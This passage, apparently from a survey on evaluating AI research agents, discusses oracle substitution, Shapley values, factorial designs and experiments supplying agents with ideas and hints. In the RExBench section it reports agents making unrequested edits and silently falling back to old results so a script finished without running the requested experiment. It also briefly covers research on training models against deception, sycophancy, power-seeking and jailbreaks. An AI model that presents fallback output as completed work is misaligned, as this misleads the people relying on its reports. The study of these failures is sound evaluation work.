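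A stage can have a large Shapley value even if improving it alone adds almost nothing. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) studies search agents with models improved through reinforcement learning, and tests the trained model in all 16 combinations of four roles. For Qwen2.5-3B, using the trained model only for reasoning raised the share of exactly correct answers by 18.8 points, close to that role's Shapley value of 20.6. For Llama-3.2-3B, the same change added only 0.1 points, but the role's Shapley value was 10.3. Of that value, 5.7 points came from pairs of roles, mostly reasoning combined with decision-making, and 4.5 came from larger groups.

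*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang et al., 2025) applies Shapley values to the modules of a language-model agent. Its benchmark, CapaBench, has over 1,500 tasks, including shopping, mathematics, theorem proving and operating-system commands. The agent has four modules (planning, reasoning, action and reflection), each with its own prompt. By default, a small model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, runs all four. The experimenters tested all 16 combinations of default and replacement modules for each of nine replacement models. The replacement modules could still make mistakes, so the values describe the effect of a stronger stage rather than a correct one.

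The published results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 250 algebra problems allow a comparison between one cumulative order and the Shapley values:

| Module that Claude runs | Success | Change in points | Shapley value in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | | |
| Planning | 18.4% | −3.2 | 2.1 |
| Action, as well as the above | 63.2% | 44.8 | 39.8 |
| Reasoning, as well as the above | 78.0% | 14.8 | 17.7 |
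| Reflection, as well as the above | 84.4% | 6.4 | 3.1 |

Action is far ahead in both columns. The drop after replacing planning is eight problems out of 250, which may well be noise. But the leading module changed with the task. For the same model, action accounted for 66 of the 80 points gained in theorem proving, and reasoning for 46 of the 60 points gained on operating-system tasks.

The evidence is mixed for Yang and colleagues' conclusion that combining modules with high Shapley values reliably improves an agent. They built an agent using the model with the highest Shapley value for each module. It scored 88.4% on algebra, against 86.8% for the best single model, but 83.8% on mathematics as a whole, below the 86.6% that Qwen2.5-32B reached alone. A likely reason is that each value was measured with the module working alongside Llama or its own model's modules, never alongside the other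 models in the final mix.

The absolute values also depend on the default model, and they shifted when Yang and colleagues changed the default to GPT-3.5-turbo on the robot tasks. The ranking of any two test models stayed the same in 92% of comparisons for reasoning but only 58% for reflection, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Choosing which combinations to run

An experimenter can correct one stage at a time, correct stages cumulatively as Ng did, or test every combination of corrected stages (a full factorial design). The same system can look very different under these designs. The table shows the results of each design for the four independent stages above, in percentage points.

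| Stage | One at a time | Cumulative, idea first | Cumulative, selection first | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 16.8 | 16.8 | 60 | 35.75 |
| Plan | 2.8 | 7 | 8 | 9.75 |
| Code | 11.2 | 35 | 16 | 28.05 |
| Selection | 4.8 | 30 | 4.8 | 15.25 |
| Sum | 35.6 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 88.8 |

The idea stage is the weakest, but it ranks third by gain in the cumulative design that substitutes it first. Changing only the order of substitution raises the gain from selection from 4.8 points when it comes first to 30 when it comes last.

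*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) makes this case against cumulative fixing for object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around things in photographs. Its toolbox sorts a detector's mistakes into six types: wrong label, badly placed box, both at once, duplicate box, background mistaken for an object, and missed object. An oracle for each type corrects the label, moves the box, deletes the false detection, or removes missed objects from the count. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Applying all six oracles together gives 100, but the toolbox measures each oracle's gain from the uncorrected detector.

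The reason is that correcting errors cumulatively favours whichever type is corrected last. Precision is the share of detections that are right, so a detector with 50 right and 50 wrong detections has a precision of 50%. Deleting 25 of the wrong ones raises it to 67%, and deleting the other 25 raises it to 100%, a gain twice as large for the same number of corrections. The standard evaluation toolkit for COCO, a widely used image dataset, corrected background errors second to last. When Bolya and colleagues swapped the order of background and classification errors, the apparent contribution of background errors shrank drastically. They also argue that cumulative gains don't reflect practice, because no team eliminates every localisation error before it starts on classification. *TIVE* (2022), a later toolbox for video, takes the same position.

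This is a good argument for using single gains to choose the next repair, but single gains omit any improvement that comes only from making repairs together. The detector Mask R-CNN originally scored 58.1. Removing all false positives added 15.9 points, and removing all false negatives instead added 17.8. Adding both gains to the original score gives 91.8, so the remaining 8.2 points, up to 100, appear only when both kinds of error are removed. In the idea-and-code example, single gains omit 38 of 50 points, and a team relying on single gains would probably abandon the idea stage by mistake.

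Another limitation is that the toolbox identifies types of error, not faulty components, because it edits a file of finished predictions without rerunning anything. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) found that the errors the toolbox labels as localisation mostly came from the detector's classification component. In a research pipeline, the equivalent would be a wrong conclusion caused by a bad plan.

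The bottleneck can also depend on the pass mark. When a predicted box had to overlap the true box by only 50%, correcting missed objects gave Mask R-CNN its largest gain on COCO, 7.0 points, compared with 6.2 for correcting localisation. When the required overlap was 90%, correcting localisation gave 55.1 points and correcting missed objects gave 4.9. Similarly, a research agent graded on whether its code runs could have a different bottleneck from the same agent graded by conference reviewers.

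The case for a full factorial design is that it measures every interaction, and the case against is the number of configurations:

| Stages | One at a time or cumulative | Single oracles and all pairs | Full factorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| 6 | 7 | 22 | 64 |
| 7 | 8 | 29 | 128 |

A factorial design needs fewer runs in each configuration, however. With 16 configurations of 25 runs each, every stage has its oracle in 200 runs and lacks it in the other 200. The total is 400 runs, whereas testing four stages separately with 200 runs per configuration takes 1,000. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* recommends factorial trials of therapy components for this reason.

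However, the 400 runs estimate each stage's average effect over all states of the other stages, not the gain in the system as built. For the idea stage above, the average effect is about 34 points and the gain is 16.8. An interaction between two stages also takes about four times as many runs to detect as an average effect of the same size.

*The Role of Machine Learning and Design of Experiments*, a review for biomaterials researchers, describes the fractional factorial design, which requires running only a half or a quarter of the combinations. It is appropriate only if interactions are negligible compared with the main effects. Stages in series interact by construction, so a fractional design would mix those interactions into the estimates of individual stages' effects.

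Even testing every combination of components can give results that are hard to interpret. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Ming Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection), without oracles. On a question-answering benchmark with an 8-billion-parameter model, a formula with one effect per component explained 92% of the variation between combinations. Adding a term for every pair raised this to 94% but made the formula worse at predicting combinations left out of the fit. Liu concludes that the effects were mostly additive, but also reports that some components hurt in one combination and helped in another. Some of those reversals may be noise. Tool use alone scored 0.284 in the initial sweep but averaged 0.233 over ten random seeds, and the best score in a table of single runs tends to be an overestimate.

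A reasonable compromise is to run each oracle alone, all oracles together, and all oracles but one. For six stages, that takes 14 configurations, including the baseline with no oracles. These runs measure the gain from correcting each stage first and from correcting it last. If the two gains are close, interactions probably don't matter much for that stage. If they are far apart, as with 2 and 40 points for the idea, the next runs should test the pairs that include that stage.

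### From a perfect stage to an attainable one

Substituting an oracle measures the gain from a perfect stage, which nobody can build. Rausand therefore defines a second measure, the "credible improvement potential", which is the gain from replacing the component with the best version that someone could realistically make. For independent stages in series, raising one stage's success rate from p to p′ multiplies the end-to-end success rate by p′ / p.

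Suppose that a year of work could raise either the idea stage from 0.40 to 0.45 or the code stage from 0.50 to 0.90. Improving the idea stage would give 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.126, a gain of 1.4 points. Improving the code stage would give 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.2016, a gain of about 9 points, even though the oracle gain is larger for the idea stage (16.8 points against 11.2). The idea stage would have to reach 0.72 to match the improved code stage.

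If the stages are independent, the gain from improving one stage is its oracle gain times the share of its failures that the improvement removes. Raising the idea stage's success rate from 0.40 to 0.45 removes a twelfth of its failures, so the gain is a twelfth of its oracle gain of 16.8, or 1.4. The improved code removes four fifths of the code stage's failures, so the gain is four fifths of 11.2, or about 9. A team can use its own estimate of the share, though that is usually the least certain number in the calculation.

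When stages tend to fail on the same tasks, the gain from an improvement depends on which failures it removes. In the example with easy and hard tasks, a perfect idea added 9 points. Half of that gain comes from the easy tasks, which contain only a tenth of the idea failures, because the code usually works there. An improvement that fixed only those failures would therefore add 4.5 points. Real improvements probably start with the easier failures, so the proportional rule may underestimate their gains.

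*Agents that Matter* (2026) has some direct evidence that a component's importance can differ from its room for improvement. It measured each agent's effect in multi-agent systems by removing the agent, swapping its model, and optimising its prompt. On a programming benchmark, removing the agent that writes the code cut success by more than 0.6 in two arrangements of the agents, while optimising its prompt gained only 0.02 to 0.03. Prompt optimisation is a fairly weak intervention, though, and a better model or more training might have achieved more. Another way to estimate an attainable gain is to replace the oracle with a stronger model's output, as Li and colleagues did.

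Part of an oracle gain can also come from errors in the answer key. When Bolya and colleagues inspected Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident background errors, they attributed about half to bad or ambiguous annotations in the dataset. A better detector can't gain those points without reproducing the annotators' mistakes. Similarly, a research agent can be marked wrong for a sound conclusion that differs from a flawed published one.

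### When the gain is time

A stage can also hold a project back by being slow. If a stage takes a share f of a project's time, removing that time entirely makes the project at most 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. If coding takes 60% of a project, instant code makes the project 2.5 times as fast. If finding the idea takes 5%, an instant idea makes it only 1.05 times as fast. More realistically, if a stage becomes s times as fast, the project becomes 1 / (1 − f + f / s) times as fast. When coding takes 60% of the time, making it ten times as fast makes the project about 2.2 times as fast.

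The limit assumes that stages run one after another and that the other stages take as long as before. But a correct plan could also shorten other stages by preventing experiments that would later need repeating, and the saving would then exceed the planning time. Faster coding could lengthen other stages, for instance if people need more time to check the code.

If a team can repeat attempts until one works, and can recognise the one that did, the average time per success is the time per attempt divided by P. Making a stage both perfect and instant then makes successes 1 / (p_i × (1 − f_i)) times as frequent. Suppose that in the four-stage example the idea takes 5% of the time and the code 60%. Successes would become 2.6 times as frequent if the idea stage were perfect and instant, and 5 times as frequent if the code stage were. Code would therefore be the bottleneck, even though the idea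 fails more often. The calculation doesn't apply to projects that aren't limited by time, such as the one in which Kirgis and colleagues' agent stopped exploring with 110 hours left.

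## Supplying the research idea

A research project starts with an idea, and a bad one can spoil every later stage. The experiments that come closest to supplying an agent with a good idea have found small gains or none. The agents' own ideas may have been good enough, but there are several other explanations.

### Human ideas in seven research competitions

*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) collects seven problems from machine-learning competitions that conferences hosted between 2022 and 2024. In one, the agent has to merge several language models into one that keeps their various skills. In another, it has to forecast rainfall from satellite images, and in a third, it has to make a trained model "forget" part of its training data without losing accuracy on the rest. Each problem comes with baseline code that runs, and the agent can edit only the files that contain the method.

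The experiment on ideas used GPT-4o in a scaffold called MLAB, which alternates between reasoning and actions such as editing a file or running a script. The agent worked alone, with an idea that the researchers had extracted from a leading paper or a top competitor's report, or with an idea from another AI system called Chain-of-Ideas. Chain-of-Ideas ran on OpenAI's o1 model and arranges earlier papers into chains to generate new ideas. The agent made eight attempts per task in each condition, with a limit of 50 steps and five hours per attempt (twice that for rainfall).

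Within an attempt, the version with the best score on development data went on to the hidden test. The reported score is the best of the eight attempts, as a share of the distance between the baseline and the top human entry:

score = 100 × (agent − baseline) / (top human − baseline)

A score of 0 matches the baseline, 100 matches the top human entry, and a negative score is worse than the baseline. The last two rows of the table are recalculated from the scores above them.

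| Task | Unaided | Human idea | AI idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall prediction | 47.5 | 12.3 | 39.4 |
| Machine unlearning | −18.0 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Backdoor trigger recovery | 10.4 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Model merging | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Product recommendation | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Action localisation in video | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Cross-domain meta-learning | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Average | 5.4 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
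| Average without rainfall | −1.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Average without rainfall and unlearning | 1.7 | 1.1 | −0.3 |

The average gain from human ideas across all tasks is −1.9 points, but it is negative only because of rainfall prediction. Excluding that task, the average gain is +3.7 points. Excluding both rainfall prediction and machine unlearning, it is −0.6. Human ideas raised the score on three tasks, lowered it on three and left one unchanged.

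If the seven tasks are treated as a sample, the standard error of the average gain is about 6.6 points, more than three times the gain itself. With differences this variable, an experimenter would need roughly 100 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points. Some of the tasks also provide almost no information. On meta-learning, six of the seven configurations (five models working alone, plus GPT-4o with each of the two kinds of idea) scored exactly −4.9. They probably all failed in the same way, and it is hard to see how any idea could have shown a gain there.

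Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did well unaided on the rainfall task because similar solutions, such as variants of a standard image network called U-Net, are easy to find online. If so, the model already had a workable approach that it knew how to code, and the human idea may have replaced it with a better one that the model couldn't code as well. The result could also come from a single lucky attempt, because the score is the best of eight attempts.

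On machine unlearning, the ideas seem to have steered the agent away from a bad approach. The best unaided attempt scored well below the baseline, while both kinds of idea took the agent above it. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored −94.7 without a supplied idea. It first trained the target model to get the unwanted data wrong, and only then retrained it on the data it was supposed to keep. Zhang and colleagues think it failed because it handled the two goals in separate phases rather than together.

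Human ideas did better on another measure in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if it closed at least 5% of the gap to the top human entry, and estimated the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed. Human ideas raised this chance, and appeared to raise it more than AI ideas did. This fits the scores in the table, where the best attempts with human ideas pass the 5% mark on three tasks and the best unaided attempts pass it on two. The two measures give different results because the threshold ignores how far an attempt exceeds it. Rainfall counts as a success both without human ideas (47.5) and with them (12.3), so the largest loss from human ideas does not affect this measure.

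They also tested how to divide a fixed number of attempts between ideas, and found no significant difference between trying one idea eight times, two ideas four times each, or four ideas twice each. For this agent, then, trying a second AI-generated idea helped about as much as trying the first one again.

### Can the agent carry out a good idea?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a consistent gain to agents' trouble implementing good ideas as well as generating them. Some of their evidence supports this. Logs from Gemini-exp-1206, which had the best average score of the models working alone, indicate that it fixed only 17.2% of the errors it met when running code, and none of the value, runtime or assertion errors. However, these logs come from a different model working without supplied ideas, and another language model judged whether each error was fixed.

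The scoring formula provides a second check, because a top competitor's idea combined with that competitor's own code scores 100 by definition. GPT-4o with human ideas averaged 3.5. If the agent had lacked only the idea, it should have scored much higher. The comparison is loose, because some of the ideas came from papers instead of winning entries, and the competitors probably worked for much longer than five hours. But it suggests that most of the remaining gap comes after the idea stage.

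Several things could have gone wrong after the idea stage. The agent may have misunderstood the idea, written faulty code, or chosen bad settings. It may also have ignored the idea, and the scores alone can't rule this out. Zhang and colleagues had o1 summarise the idea behind each implementation so that it could rate the idea's quality. Comparing those summaries with the supplied ideas would be an easy way to check whether the agent followed the ideas it was given.

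GPT-4o, a 2024 model, made almost no progress on four of the seven tasks in any condition. A weak agent is a poor test of the value of ideas, because it may fail whichever idea it is given.

### A human starting point for stronger agents

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) uses agents that run on Claude Opus 4.8 and can clearly do the engineering. They try to train a small open model to show less of one unwanted behaviour, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Four agents first survey the literature. Five research agents then work on the same problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposes a method, trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, gets a score from a separate evaluator and posts the result on a shared forum.

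The score combines results from three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measures how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closes, as a fraction. The final score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall. A method is disqualified if it clearly damages the model's general abilities.

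The human ideas came from 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and for 2.5 years on average. They had up to eight hours for each idea and wrote 30, covering seven of the ten behaviours. Nobody knew whether the ideas would work, so they avoid the leakage that comes with published ideas, but for the same reason they are not really an oracle. Chen and colleagues first implemented each idea as written, with no chance to revise it. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

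They then launched 30 new runs that each started from one of the human ideas, and compared them with 30 runs on the same seven behaviours in which the agents chose their own direction. They instructed the agents given a human idea to implement it faithfully first, then improve it, and to switch to another mechanism only if it clearly performed better after the idea had been given a fair try. The two groups reached similar scores.

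Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that current agents may not need research direction from experienced people. But they say that the comparison "does not test whether human ideas help", because both groups read the same literature survey, which is full of human ideas. The comparison tests only whether it matters who picks the starting point.

Some evidence suggests that the survey was important. When Chen and colleagues removed it from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing the forum, which let the agents build on one another's results, lowered the share by about six points. Each condition was run only once, and the full system scored 23.3% in one comparison and 29.4% in the other, so these effects may be partly noise. Still, removing the agents' access to published ideas probably comes closer to testing whether human ideas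 help than changing the starting point does.

The starting idea was also a small part of the treatment. A run's best method is chosen from roughly 150 scored methods, and the supplied idea directly determines only the early ones. A separate experiment on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests) shows that its influence can fade quickly. Chen and colleagues ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents got the same idea, and seven in which each agent got a different one. The teams without human ideas finished highest, but the differences were within the margin of error.

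To see why variety didn't help, they sorted every proposed method into one of eight families and calculated the entropy of each team's recent methods. Entropy is 0 bits when all the methods belong to one family and 3 bits when they are spread evenly over all eight. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, and teams with one shared idea started at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and all three types of team ended up near 0.4 bits. In the main runs, the variety of ideas did not correlate with performance across all ten behaviours.

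The agents' own ideas may also have been much like the human ones, and a supplied idea can't add much if the agent would soon have had nearly the same one. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both train the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure, using its own honest answers as the target. They differ mainly in the details of the training data. The agents' method closed 82% of the gap.

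Chen and colleagues also tried changing the idea stage without human help. In two more runs, an AI judge with web search had to rate a proposal as surprising enough before the agents could train it. This raised the winning method's novelty rating from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking. The human ideas had averaged 36 and 41. Benchmark scores were as good as before or better. In a separate audit, in which another model makes up scenarios to provoke the behaviour, the novel method was much safer on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. With one run per behaviour, it is hard to conclude more than that forcing novelty didn't hurt the benchmark scores.

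These results come from a task where a method takes half an hour to train and a program scores it. On such a task, an agent can quickly replace a bad idea, because it can see from the next score that the idea was bad. The starting idea would probably matter more if each test took a week, and Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow on problems that need long runs.

### Research questions without a score

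Most research questions don't come with an automatic score. Kirgis and colleagues gave two such questions to the same model, Opus 4.8. One asked how language models' personas are structured and how people can control them. The other asked for a method to detect when the kind of data a tabular model receives has changed. Their study didn't supply the model with ideas, but it offers some evidence about the idea stage.

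The original authors said the agents' first hypotheses were close to their own early approaches. On the personas paper, the reviewer gave 3 out of 4 for originality but only 2 for quality and 1 for clarity. If the idea stage means the opening hypothesis, it doesn't look like the bottleneck here.

The ideas got worse as the projects went on. On the personas question, the agent had planned to compare three methods and spend 36 to 48 hours exploring. When a quick test of the first gave some positive results, it dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. One of its main hopes for that method then failed an early test, and the agent made more modest claims. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, noted that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

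These agents seem to have been reasonably good at finding an opening hypothesis but bad at replacing it. An oracle that supplied a single idea at the start would correct only the opening hypothesis, so it would matter whether the oracle supplied an idea once or every time the agent needed a new one.

The agents had plenty of warning that they needed a new idea. The AI reviewers they were instructed to consult raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that several more weeks would not have led either agent to a positive result. The runs ended with more than half of the model credits unspent, so the agents had enough money to try new ideas.

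The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite problem. It spent its $3,000 of credits in just over two days, mostly on trying one hypothesis after another, and scaled up a candidate only when most of the money was gone. A good idea at the start might have helped that run more by saving most of the cost of the search. The same oracle could therefore help two agents with equally poor papers by quite different amounts.

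The experts said that the hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, but this doesn't show that they resembled the approaches in the experts' finished papers. The experts had worked on the questions for months and had probably learned which early approaches to abandon. Giving an agent the final approach would be a stronger treatment than giving it the opening one, but it would also cause more leakage.

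### Ideas from both sources, with people doing the work

In all these experiments, agents carry out the ideas, so a weak result can come from either the idea or its execution. The alternative is to have people do the work and vary only the source of the idea. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this with 43 experienced researchers in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They reused ideas from an earlier study, in which people and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas for projects on prompting language models, and other experts rated the agent's ideas as more novel than the human ones.

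In the new study, each researcher chose preferred topics and then received a random idea on one of those topics, without knowing who or what had written it. Nineteen researchers got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset or the baselines, but not the method. Fifty-eight expert reviewers then scored the papers without knowing the source of the ideas. Each paper received four or five reviews.

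The two groups seem to have executed their ideas about equally well. Reviewers gave nearly identical scores for how faithfully the papers followed the ideas (6.5 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.4 for AI ideas) and for the quality of the code. The researchers with AI ideas spent fewer hours (94 versus 113) but reported knowing their topics slightly better. The table gives the average scores out of 10 before and after researchers carried out the ideas.

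| Measure | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.91 | 4.73 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.83 | 4.13 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 4.60 | 3.41 | 3.97 |

In Si and colleagues' study, reviewers scored the AI ideas higher than the human ideas on every measure before execution, but lower on every measure afterwards. The study's firmest result is that the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. This shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but not necessarily that AI ideas lead to worse projects.

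For oracle substitution, the more relevant comparison is between the last two columns. Replacing an AI idea with a human one, while people do the rest, raises the overall score by about 0.6 points out of 10. This difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. It is significant when every review counts as an independent observation, but reviews of the same paper are not independent, so the first test is more trustworthy. The human ideas were probably somewhat better, but the study was too small to confirm it.

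The scores also differ a lot within each source. In the eight randomly chosen projects that Si and colleagues published, overall scores ran from 2.3 to 5.0 for the AI ideas and from 3.0 to 5.3 for the human ones. Some of that spread is disagreement between reviewers, but it is much wider than the 0.6-point gap between the two averages. Picking the better ideas from either source might therefore help more than changing the source.

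Nobody seems to know how to do that in advance. For most measures, scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated, and for the AI ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. Zhang and colleagues found something similar on MLRC-Bench, where an AI judge's rating of a method's innovativeness had a correlation of −0.06 with its performance. The comments that Si and colleagues collected help explain this. Reviewers of an unexecuted idea often assumed the method would work and judged how interesting it would be, while reviewers of a finished paper noticed missing baselines, high costs and weak effects.

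One practical difference between the sources was that six of the AI ideas called for people to evaluate the output, for instance native speakers of several languages. The researchers used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money, and reviewers then criticised one of the resulting papers for lacking human evaluation. Removing these six projects didn't change the main findings.

This makes an idea oracle difficult to build. If experts can't tell beforehand which ideas will work, an experimenter has to choose between proven ideas, which bring leakage, and typical expert ideas. Typical expert ideas would probably give a much smaller gain, since the human ideas here averaged only about 4 out of 10 after execution.

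The study covers only projects on prompting, with AI ideas from a 2024 model, so its comparison of sources may well be out of date. The method is still useful but expensive. Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 per project and $115,000 for all 43, before reviewing and computing costs.

### Reading a gain near zero

If supplying a good idea doesn't improve results, poor execution is the first explanation to consider. If an agent can carry out a workable idea only 5% of the time, even a perfect idea can't raise its success rate above 5%, and detecting a rise from 1% to 5% would take about 280 runs per arm. Supplying working code along with the idea would show whether poor execution was hiding the gain.

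The agent may also have failed to use the supplied idea. The experimenter can check this by asking someone who doesn't know which condition each run came from to label its final method as the supplied idea, a variant of it or something else. Chen and colleagues did a partial version of this check by classifying every method into families, and found that the agents settled into one family whatever they started from. In a long search, moving away from the supplied idea isn't necessarily a fault, because the agent may have found something better.

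If the agent did use the supplied idea and could carry it out, the idea may have been no better than the one the agent would have had. This is probably part of the explanation for the result of Chen and colleagues, and it is the only one of these cases in which the idea stage is working well. One test is to give some runs an idea that is known to be bad. If those runs end up with the same scores, the system is insensitive to its starting idea and the experiment gives little evidence about idea quality. Chen and colleagues already have most of the data for a version of this test. They scored each of the 30 human ideas by itself before using it as a starting point, so they could check, for each behaviour, whether runs that began with a higher-scoring idea also finished higher.

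Finally, there may be a real gain that the experiment had too few tasks to show. This is the main difficulty with MLRC-Bench, where leaving out one task changes the sign of the result.

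## Supplying plans and hints

An idea is a claim to test, and a plan specifies how to test it. One of the tasks for AI agents in *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference. It follows up an earlier paper that tested whether language models can learn a made-up word from a definition in the prompt. The follow-up idea is that a model should find it harder to learn a new meaning for an existing word. The plan specifies that the replacement words come from three groups (common words, rare words and all words), and that each matches the part of speech and ending of the word it replaces. Everything else stays as in the original experiment, which is the control. The plan may also name the files to change and the order of the steps.

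A plan therefore has two layers, the experimental design and a coding plan that covers files, functions and steps. A person can supply either one, and each compensates for a different weakness in the agent. *RExBench* gives every agent the design and varies only how much of the coding plan it gets, so the benchmark can't show whether agents are good at designing experiments.

### Hints as doses

Graded hints supply increasing amounts of the correct plan, and each level has to include everything in the level below it. They work like increasing doses of a drug in a medical study, where a real effect should normally grow with the dose until it levels off.

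The shape of the curve can expose other problems besides leakage. A correct hint that the agent understands shouldn't lower success, so a falling curve suggests that the hint is wrong, the agent misuses it, or there were too few runs.

### Twelve research extensions

*RExBench* has 12 tasks, each an extension of published AI research. The agent gets the paper, its code and an expert's instructions. For each task, a researcher at PhD-student level or above wrote a gold solution, and at least one coauthor validated it. The team keeps the solutions in private repositories, so models should not have seen them in training. It runs the agent's code on the same hardware as the gold solution and compares the numbers. Deterministic results must match exactly, and others must fall within two standard deviations of the mean of five gold runs. Edwards and colleagues saw no wrong solution pass or correct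 one fail.

They combined six models, dating from December 2024 to August 2025, with two scaffolds, aider and OpenHands, to make 12 agents. Aider writes all its edits in a single pass, while OpenHands lets the model search and edit the code over many steps. Neither scaffold let the model run Python, so no agent could test its code. Each agent attempted each task five times at each hint level, for a total of 60 attempts per task at each level.

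The first level of hints helps the agent find things such as the function to edit, the file that describes the hyperparameters, or the ID of a special token. The second level adds a list of concrete steps from the gold solution, which Edwards and colleagues expected to raise success substantially. The table gives the share of successful attempts reported in the April 2026 version of the paper.

| Agent | No hints | Where to look | Where to look and steps |
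|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Claude 4 Sonnet | 33% | 43% | 43% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 27% | 37% | 43% |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 40% | 35% |
| OpenHands, o4-mini | 8% | 22% | 13% |
| OpenHands, o1 | 0% | 8% | 3% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| aider, Claude 4 Sonnet | 13% | 20% | 17% |
| aider, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8% | 10% | 5% |
| aider, o4-mini | 3% | 20% | 17% |
| aider, GPT-5 | 2% | 0% | 8% |
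| aider, o1 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| aider, DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 10% | 17% | 16% |

The best agent succeeded in 33% of attempts unaided and 43% with hints. On average, the first level of hints raised the success rate by about 7 percentage points, and the second added nothing. With the second level, four agents did better than with the first, six did worse and two did the same. DeepSeek-R1 in aider never succeeded, often because it wrote no code, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in aider did slightly worse with both levels than with neither. Edwards and colleagues suggest that an agent needs some basic competence before it can use a hint. This fits a pipeline whose stages run in series, because the success rates of the stages multiply, so improving one stage helps little if another almost always fails.

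In a later test using OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, succeeded in 42% of attempts without hints, 62% with the first level of hints and 50% with both levels. Adding the second level again failed to help. The 43% ceiling therefore applies only to the original 12 agents.

The average is flat at the second level because the second level of hints had large, opposite effects on two tasks. One asks the agent to measure the complexity of programs by counting the independent paths through them. Averaged over the 12 agents, success on this task was 18% without hints, 23% with the first level and 58% with both levels. The other, Entity Tracking, asks the agent to evaluate a model that handles images as well as text. Average success on it was 10%, 48% and 20% in the same three conditions. Without Entity Tracking, the overall averages would be 10%, 14% and 16%, rising with each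 level of hints. Without the program-complexity task, they would be 9%, 16% and 13%. Twelve tasks are too few to determine how success changes with the level of hints.

There are also too few tasks to measure one agent's gain precisely. The best agent gained 10 points from the first level, but its gains on individual tasks ranged from −40 to +80 points. The standard error across tasks is about 11 points, so its true gain could easily be zero.

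It is unclear why the detailed hints hurt on Entity Tracking. With the first level of hints, Claude Opus 4.5 in OpenHands solved the task in all five runs. With both levels it solved none, although its code ran every time. Several other agents also did much worse with the steps, so the steps may easily lead to a slightly different experiment. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands solved the task in all five runs with the same steps.

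### The failures that remained

Hints can't do much about most of the errors Edwards and colleagues describe. Many programs crashed, often because of an invalid value such as a wrong chat template or parameter. Other attempts produced no edits, and a few ran past the 12-hour limit. Agents seem to have had less trouble finding the right files to edit. Without hints, the best agent edited 76% of the files the experts had edited, and both levels of hints raised this only to 89%.

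Stronger models produced more code that ran but gave wrong numbers. In OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 6 such failures and Claude 4 Sonnet had 24. The team examined these failures in the two best agents and found about twice as many logic errors as wrong values. It rated 16 of 24 errors as easy to fix with a small local change.

Some of the harder failures came from unrequested edits. For instance, GPT-5 changed the path of an output file, so the grading script could not find the results. In another task, the two best agents misused a language-processing library. Their code caught the resulting error and fell back on the parse tree from the original paper, so the script finished without running the new experiment.

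The agents would probably have fixed many of the crashes if they could have run their code. The gains in *RExBench* therefore show how much a coding plan helps agents that write code without testing it, and a plan might help an agent that can test its code more. Wrong numbers are harder to catch than crashes because the output looks normal.

### Expert knowledge that names unfamiliar tools

*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2024) reports an earlier and simpler version of this experiment. Its 102 tasks come from 44 published papers in bioinformatics, chemistry, geography and psychology, and each requires the agent to write one Python program. In one condition, the agent also got up to three pieces of knowledge from an expert, such as a definition, a formula or an example of how to use a tool. For a task on predicting drug toxicity, the expert named a particular way to represent molecules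 and the software library that provides it. This gives the agent part of a plan, but not the order of the work.

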